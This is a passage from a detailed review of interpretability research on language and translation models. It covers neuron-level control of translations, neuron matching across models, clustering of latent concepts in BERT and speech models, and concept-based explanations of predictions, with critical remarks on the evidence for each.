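2. For every neuron in the encoder, measure how well its value on an English word predicts the property of the Spanish word.
3. On each word whose property is to change, overwrite the best neuron, or the best few, with a new value α.
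4. Let the decoder translate, and count a success if the English word now corresponds to a Spanish word with the desired property.

The new value is

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂),

where μ₁ is the neuron's average on words with the original property, μ₂ is its average on words with the desired one, and β sets how far to go. Suppose a neuron averages −0.4 for the past tense and 0.6 for the present. With β = −1, α is −0.4 + 1 = 0.6, exactly the present-tense average. With β = −2 it is 1.6, well beyond that average.

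| Change | Neurons overwritten | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Overwriting more than five neurons did not help with number or gender. The researchers suspect that the network spreads these properties more widely than it does tense.

Of 1,225 past-tense words, 820 became present, only 85 stayed in the past, and 311 no longer corresponded to any word with a tense. When the change was from present to past, 1,363 of 3,235 words lost their tense. Bau and colleagues call losing tense a partial success, but some of these cases could equally be garbled translations or mistakes by the software that pairs the words. At the best setting for tense, the translations lost about 2 BLEU points. Even a perfect change of tense would lower the score, because BLEU compares the output with a human translation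 in the original tense.

In one example, the model normally translated "The interested parties" as "Las partes interesadas". When the researchers set a number neuron to 0.125 on the word "parties", the model produced the singular "La parte interesada". They changed the neuron only on the noun, but the article and adjective also became singular, probably because the decoder fits each new word to the ones around it. Setting the neuron to 0.5 produced "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but meaningless. The researchers acknowledge that they picked their examples.

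Changing a neuron's value and seeing the translation change provides causal evidence that no probe can. But it doesn't show that the decoder normally gets tense from that neuron. The outputs of a standard LSTM lie between −1 and 1. To put "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" into the present tense, the researchers used −1 for Russian and 0 for Spanish, but 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. Values that large never occur in normal operation, and they can change the output even if the neuron usually plays a minor part. Bau and colleagues also don't report the effect of overwriting a randomly chosen neuron in the same way. The example with grammatical number is better evidence because its value, 0.125, is within the normal range.

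The evidence that matching neurons matter comes from the erasure results. The control experiment does not directly support this idea, because the researchers chose the neurons based on how well each one predicted labels.

Part of the motivation was to reduce gender bias. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", but Google Translate at the time turned Turkish sentences into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". Belinkov told MIT News that if you can trace the neurons for gender, "maybe you can intervene somehow" to reduce the bias, but added that the method was "still a work in progress".

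A 21% success rate was too low to remedy gender bias, and the experiment's examples concern the grammatical gender of things, not the gender of people. Most Spanish nouns for things have a fixed gender, so the model could only change it by switching to a near-synonym, such as from the feminine "cuestiones" to the masculine "temas" for "questions". The researchers did not test whether they could make the model translate "doctor" as female, which may be easier. Even reliable control over gender would not settle which one to choose, because the Turkish sentence doesn't specify it.

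### Do neurons match across different designs?

The 18 models differed in their training data and target languages but shared the same design. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020), Wu, Belinkov and colleagues compared ten language models that also differed in design. John Wu was at MIT, and the co-authors again came from both institutions. The models had 3 to 24 layers and included versions of ELMo, BERT and XLNet, along with OpenAI's early GPT and GPT-2. All ten processed the same annotated English sentences.

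The measures follow the same progression as the earlier rankings. For single neurons, Wu and colleagues took the MaxCorr idea, found each neuron's best match in another layer and averaged the correlations over the whole layer. A mixed measure predicts each neuron from all the neurons in the other layer. Three more measures compare whole layers, among them SVCCA, a weighted variant of it, and centred kernel alignment (CKA):

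CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y are tables of neuron values for two layers, with one row per word and one column per neuron, and with each neuron's average subtracted from its values. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The measures can disagree. Suppose model A has one neuron for tense and one for number, and the two properties vary independently and by equal amounts. Model B also has two neurons, one for the sum of tense and number and one for the difference. CKA is 1, the maximum, because the two layers contain the same information in the same proportions. But A's tense neuron has a correlation of only 0.71 with either neuron in B. If B spread tense evenly over 100 such mixed neurons, the best match would have a correlation of 0.1.

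Something like this seems to happen in real models. Single neurons had close matches in other layers of the same model but not in models of a different design, although similarity between designs was considerable when measured with CKA. The mixed measure gave the highest similarities between models, so a neuron without a counterpart elsewhere may still correspond to a combination of neurons. Wu and colleagues present these similarities as shaded charts rather than numbers, so the size of the contrast is hard to state. They also acknowledge that different model families were trained on different data, so design may not be the only cause.

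The comparison showed that further training on a specific task changed the upper layers most, which suggested that the lower ones could be left alone. BERT's accuracy at judging sentiment was 93.0% with its bottom six layers frozen during this training, compared with 92.4% when all layers could change and 92.0% with the top six frozen.

The neuron result is compatible with Bau's, but it limits the matching idea. A neuron with no match in a model of another design could still be essential to its own model, so a low cross-model score is informative only among similar models. The type of neuron may also matter. In an LSTM, each output passes through its own nonlinear function, which gives each number a separate role. The transformer layer outputs that Wu and colleagues compared are running sums of contributions from many components, so there is less reason to expect single numbers to represent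 distinct pieces of information.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It examines the transformer's feed-forward layers, where each neuron does have its own nonlinear function. The researchers compared models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart by correlation. When they shuffled one model's values so that the words no longer lined up, only 20 to 100 matches remained, so chance explains few of the original matches.

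The number of matches grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, and their share of all neurons is 60% lower. Dravid and colleagues attribute this to features competing for limited space. In their account, the most useful features each have their own neuron in every model, while rarer features share neurons in combinations that differ between models.

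They also repeated the erasure test with a better control. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, 2,672 of 36,864 neurons (7%) had a match in GPT-2. Setting these to zero made the model far worse at predicting text than zeroing the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers. This is good support for the 2018 reasoning, in models that different organisations had trained on different data, though the researchers ran the test on only one small model. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) had reported something similar for five separately trained copies of GPT-2, in which 5% to 6% of neurons recurred. It also reported that erasing all the other neurons barely changed the output. The matched control is safer evidence, because it is hard to believe that erasing some 94% of a model's feed-forward neurons would have so little effect.

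Researchers now compare the features that sparse autoencoders extract when information isn't held in single neurons. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one set of features for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The shared set accounted for 80.3% of the variation in the models' values, compared with 83.1% for a separate set per model. Its features' values also correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of sets trained separately and matched afterwards. The result shows that a common description is possible, but because the training rewards features that work for every model, it doesn't show that each model would arrive at the same features by itself.

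## Latent concepts, later co-authors and influence

Matching neurons across models needs no labels, but researchers must then work out what each neuron responds to. After 2020, the QCRI authors instead grouped words by how similarly a model represents them, then looked for what the words in each group had in common.

### Who worked together after 2020

Neither Belinkov, by then at the Technion, nor Glass co-authored the papers on this new method. Sajjad co-authored several, although he left Doha. He was at Dalhousie University in Canada by November 2022, when Alam, Dalvi and colleagues published *ConceptX*, a platform on which people label such groups of words. Sajjad's website lists more than forty papers with Durrani, from their early work on translating Hindi into Urdu to a 2023 comparison of neuron rankings.

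Durrani and Dalvi stayed at QCRI. Durrani's home page, whose latest news is from May 2025, lists him as a Senior Scientist in Arabic Language Technologies. Interpretability is one of several projects there, alongside translation, speech synthesis and tools for processing Arabic.

### Grouping words by how BERT represents them

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* that predefined labels give a narrow view of what a model has learned, and that choosing the labels introduces human bias. They proposed a four-step alternative.

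1. Take 250,000 sentences of news, about 5 million words. Drop function words, words that occur only once and words that occur more than ten times. About 210,000 word occurrences remain.
2. Run the sentences through BERT and record the representation of each remaining word at every layer.
3. At each layer, start with every occurrence as its own cluster and keep merging clusters until 1,000 are left.
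4. Show people the words in a cluster, with their sentences, and ask whether the words form a meaningful group. If so, the group is a latent concept, and the annotators name it.

Step three always merges the two clusters A and B with the smallest value of

(n_A · n_B) / (n_A + n_B) · ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²,

where n is the number of occurrences in a cluster and μ is their average representation. This is the amount by which a merger increases the variation within clusters. Merging two single words at a distance of 1 costs 0.5, while merging two clusters of ten words whose averages are equally far apart costs 5. The method needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 words, which is why the sample was so small.

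Three annotators labelled 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's last layer and found 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used 174 labels; 152 concerned meaning and only one concerned syntax.

Some clusters reflected finer distinctions than any standard set of labels. Of two neighbouring clusters of decimal numbers, one held percentages and the other sums of money, which a part-of-speech tagger would label identically. Others separated land, sea and flying animals. One cluster put "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff, although nothing in the sentence referred to women. A researcher would need to suspect this kind of bias before training a probe to look for it.

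Dalvi and colleagues then compared all 1,000 last-layer clusters with existing categories, counting a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words belonged to one category. Parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters and capitalisation patterns matched 23%, while every other scheme matched fewer than 10%. When they merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, these matched 50% of the clusters.

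Across the layers, the clusters partly confirmed what probes had found. Shared letter sequences dominated the lowest layers, and grammatical categories were more common in the middle and higher ones. The semantic results did not fit a simple progression from form to meaning. The paper's summary places semantic relations in the higher layers, but the clusters agreed best with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, at the very bottom, before BERT has used any context. Perhaps the lower layers group words by their dictionary meaning and the higher ones by their meaning in the sentence.

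The new labels also gave linguistic correlation analysis more specific targets. It needed 19 neurons to identify Muslim names, compared with 74 for people in general. The figures come from different datasets, so they are only roughly comparable.

### What clustering leaves to the researcher

Clustering uses no labels or trained classifier, so it avoids the problem of a probe memorising its labels. But the researcher has to choose the number of clusters. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard criteria, found them unreliable, and settled on 1,000 because it avoided both very large and very small clusters. The choice affects the results, since a large cluster is less likely than a small one to have 90% of its words in one category. The 30% figure for parts of speech in BERT therefore depends partly on the use of 1,000 clusters.

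The sample leaves out function words, which make up much of the vocabulary that carries syntax. This may help explain why the annotators used only one syntactic label.

Naming the clusters also reintroduces human judgement. People can find a connection between the words in many lists, but it may not be why the model represents those words similarly. Conversely, Dalvi and colleagues note that BERT may have learned relations that people can't recognise. Like a probe, a cluster shows what a representation contains but not how the model uses it.

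### Asking a language model for the names

Labelling by hand was so slow that the annotators covered only the last layer. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) used ChatGPT to label the concepts instead. Basel Mousi's papers list a QCRI affiliation. The team released 39,000 labelled concepts and judged ChatGPT's labels accurate and richer in meaning than the human ones. They used the labels to train probes and, with Antverg and Belinkov's Probeless ranking, to look for neurons.

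This method can label many more clusters, but the labeller may have less information than the human annotators had. *From Words to Waves*, a later study of speech models by Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues, prints its prompt, which contains a list of words and an instruction to give a short label, but not the sentences. Nobody could use such a list to distinguish the cluster of percentages from the cluster of sums of money, because they differ in the surrounding words. The prompt also has no option for "these words have nothing in common", which was the annotators' verdict on 13% of BERT's clusters.

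### Concepts shared across languages

In *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces*, Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024) used clusters to compare languages within each of three multilingual models (mT5, multilingual BERT and XLM-R). They used English, German, French, Spanish and Arabic text, and introduced two measures.

For alignment, they clustered each language separately. A cluster C in one language aligns with a cluster D in another if

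(number of words in C with a translation in D) / (number of words in C) ≥ 0.8.

A cluster of ten English colour words counts as aligned if at least eight have a translation in a German cluster of similar size. The alignment score is the percentage of clusters that are aligned. For overlap, the researchers clustered all the languages together and counted the clusters in which at least two languages each made up 30% of the words. These words don't have to mean the same thing. One cluster mixed German and English words that contain "olog", as in "biology".

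Alignment generally rose with depth and then dipped in the last layers. It reached 42% between German and English in multilingual BERT after further training to recognise names of people, places and organisations. In mT5 before further training, it reached 20% in the encoder but stayed below 3% in the decoder. Overlap with English in mT5 peaked at around 80% for French and 25% for Arabic. German overlapped less than French despite being more closely related to English, so relatedness alone can't explain the overlap. Mousi and colleagues suggest that differences in word order may play a part.

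They also connect alignment with a model's ability to do a task in a language without being trained on the task in that language. After learning to recognise names in German and English only, multilingual BERT scored 77.9 out of 100 in French and 68.0 in Spanish, and both languages had become more aligned with English. Mousi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. It is also weak evidence, because they compare the trained model with one that had no training on the task and scored below 6 in every language. Anything else that increased during training would also correlate with the scores.

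*When Meanings Meet* (2026) reports a more direct test, using a technique it credits to Dumas and colleagues (2025). Researchers take the internal representation of a concept from one translation prompt and insert it into a second prompt with a different concept and different languages. If the model then produces the inserted concept in the second prompt's output language, it must be using a representation that the languages share. The study applied this test to successive training stages of EuroLLM, a multilingual model, and found that shared concept spaces appear early in training. How well a language aligns with them depends on its share of the training data.

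Joint training may not be necessary for alignment. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language. A rotation, which turns the whole space without stretching it, could recover one model's representations from another's, and every pair of models aligned better than shuffled controls. Some of the alignment that Mousi and colleagues measured may therefore come from similarities in the languages and in what people write about, rather than from one network learning them all.

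### Explaining a single prediction

Xuemin Yu, at Dalhousie's Faculty of Computer Science, worked with Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi on a more practical use of latent concepts. Most explanations of a model's decision highlight the words that influenced it, but highlighting "trump" does not show whether the model treated it as a verb, a surname or the name of a tower. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) presents LACOAT, a method that shows which cluster the word belongs to in that sentence.

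LACOAT first clusters the representations of words in the training data, into 400 or 600 clusters depending on the task. For a new sentence, it finds the influential words with integrated gradients, which score each number xᵢ in the input as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here F is the model's score for its prediction and x′ is a baseline of zeros. The integral averages how sensitive F is to xᵢ as the input changes from the baseline to its real value. LACOAT keeps the highest-scoring words that together account for half of the total score. A linear classifier then assigns each word to a cluster, and ChatGPT summarizes what the cluster has in common with the sentence. For judgements about whole sentences, the most influential "word" is usually a special marker that represents the entire sentence, so the explanation consists of similar training sentences.

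In one example, BERT wrongly classified a negative film review as positive. The matching cluster contained sentences with mixed opinions, a sign that the prediction might be unreliable. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" in the review corrected the prediction, and the new cluster was clearly negative.

Four annotators judged explanations for 50 predictions, 22 of which were wrong. A majority found the cluster relevant in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's summary helped in only 17 cases, including just one of the 22 where the model was wrong, which is when a user most needs an explanation. Yu and colleagues had withheld the predicted label from ChatGPT because, when they included it, ChatGPT justified the label whether or not it was correct.

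In a separate comparison with two other explanation methods, LACOAT matched or beat both in 89% of cases. That figure includes ties, so people did not necessarily prefer LACOAT that often.

Yu and colleagues also addressed the problem that clusters only show correlation. They averaged the representations in the most relevant cluster, subtracted this average from the sentence's last-layer representation, and checked whether the prediction changed. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length. These are the results for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT.

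| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Predictions changed | Changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

This is causal evidence, but it does not show that the particular cluster matters. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the sentiment clusters were almost entirely positive or almost entirely negative. Subtracting the average of any positive cluster would probably remove much of what makes the model classify a sentence as positive, while a random vector will rarely point in that direction. A better control would be to subtract the average of a different cluster with the same label.

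The classifier also sometimes assigns words to the wrong cluster. In BERT's last layer, it chose the right cluster for 84% of held-out words in part-of-speech tagging and 68% in sentiment analysis. The right cluster was among its top five choices at least 94% of the time, so many of the errors may come from mixing up similar clusters, but a user sees only one cluster.

### From text to speech

Ersoy and colleagues took the method to speech at Interspeech 2025. They compared BERT with HuBERT, which learns from audio alone, and with two models that handle both speech and text. A speech model divides audio into short frames rather than words, so they located each word in the recording and averaged the frames within it. They then made 600 clusters per layer and scored them against a set of linguistic categories:

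½ · (share of clusters that match a category + share of categories that match a cluster) × 100.

The second term penalises a model whose clusters all match the same few categories. BERT's clusters already matched linguistic categories in the first layers. In the speech models, such matches did not appear until the middle layers, peaked in the upper layers and were less common overall than in BERT. Many of HuBERT's clusters instead grouped words by sound, such as names that begin with the "j" of "John".

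The researchers also compared larger versions of BERT and HuBERT, both trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The two were close on positive sentences (95.0% and 93.3%), but HuBERT did worse on negative ones, at 87.5% against BERT's 93.2%. It also had few clusters of negative words. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that speech conveys negative feeling through intonation, which is hard for a model to pick out. Their data are not well suited to testing this, because the audio consisted of written reviews read by a text-to-speech system, and the synthetic voice may not have expressed the feeling.

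K-means, the less computationally demanding clustering method used in the multilingual and speech studies, raises another doubt because it assumes that clusters are roughly round, as Yu and colleagues point out. The clusters in the BERT study were irregular, so assigning new words to the nearest cluster centre had worked poorly. However, Majd Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani tested K-means in 2024 and found its concepts comparable in quality to those from the older method, which could not have handled much larger samples.

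### What others did with the work

Bisazza and Tump retested the claim that the target language affects what an encoder learns. Their study is the clearest case of outside researchers engaging with the collaboration's results, and one of the earliest. Antverg and Belinkov tested linguistic correlation analysis just as thoroughly, and the QCRI group later adopted their ranking, but Belinkov had been part of the collaboration.

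Members of the collaboration also worked to spread its methods. Belinkov and Glass published a survey of ways to analyse neural language systems in 2019. At the NAACL conference in 2021, Sajjad, Dalvi and Durrani gave a tutorial with Narine Kokhlikyan on neuron analysis and the causes of a model's predictions. The three QCRI researchers published a survey of neuron analysis in 2022. These works presented the group's methods to a wide audience, but they are not independent evidence that the audience adopted them.

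Latent concept analysis has had several uses, but the best documented are by its inventors and their co-authors. An October 2025 survey of concept descriptions cites the BERT study, and *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025), which compares speech and text models, cites *From Words to Waves*. These citations show that researchers knew of the work, but not that they used it.

Similar methods are easy to find, but similarity is poor evidence of influence. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) also clusters a model's representations and has a language model name the clusters. It gives the labeller common words, example sentences and the model's likely next words, which provides context missing from the earlier prompt. It treats the names as hypotheses and doesn't use them in the measures for finding clusters. However, it credits the labelling to Bills and colleagues (2023), who had a language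 model describe neurons, rather than to Mousi.

The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders and to activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's representations to change its output. Like latent concept analysis, a sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns without labels, but it can assign several features to one word, whereas clustering assigns the word to a single group. Steering resembles Bau's control of translations and, even more closely, Antverg and Belinkov's shifting of neurons towards another label's average. Bau's experiment came before both techniques became common in work on large language models, but that does not show that later researchers built on it.
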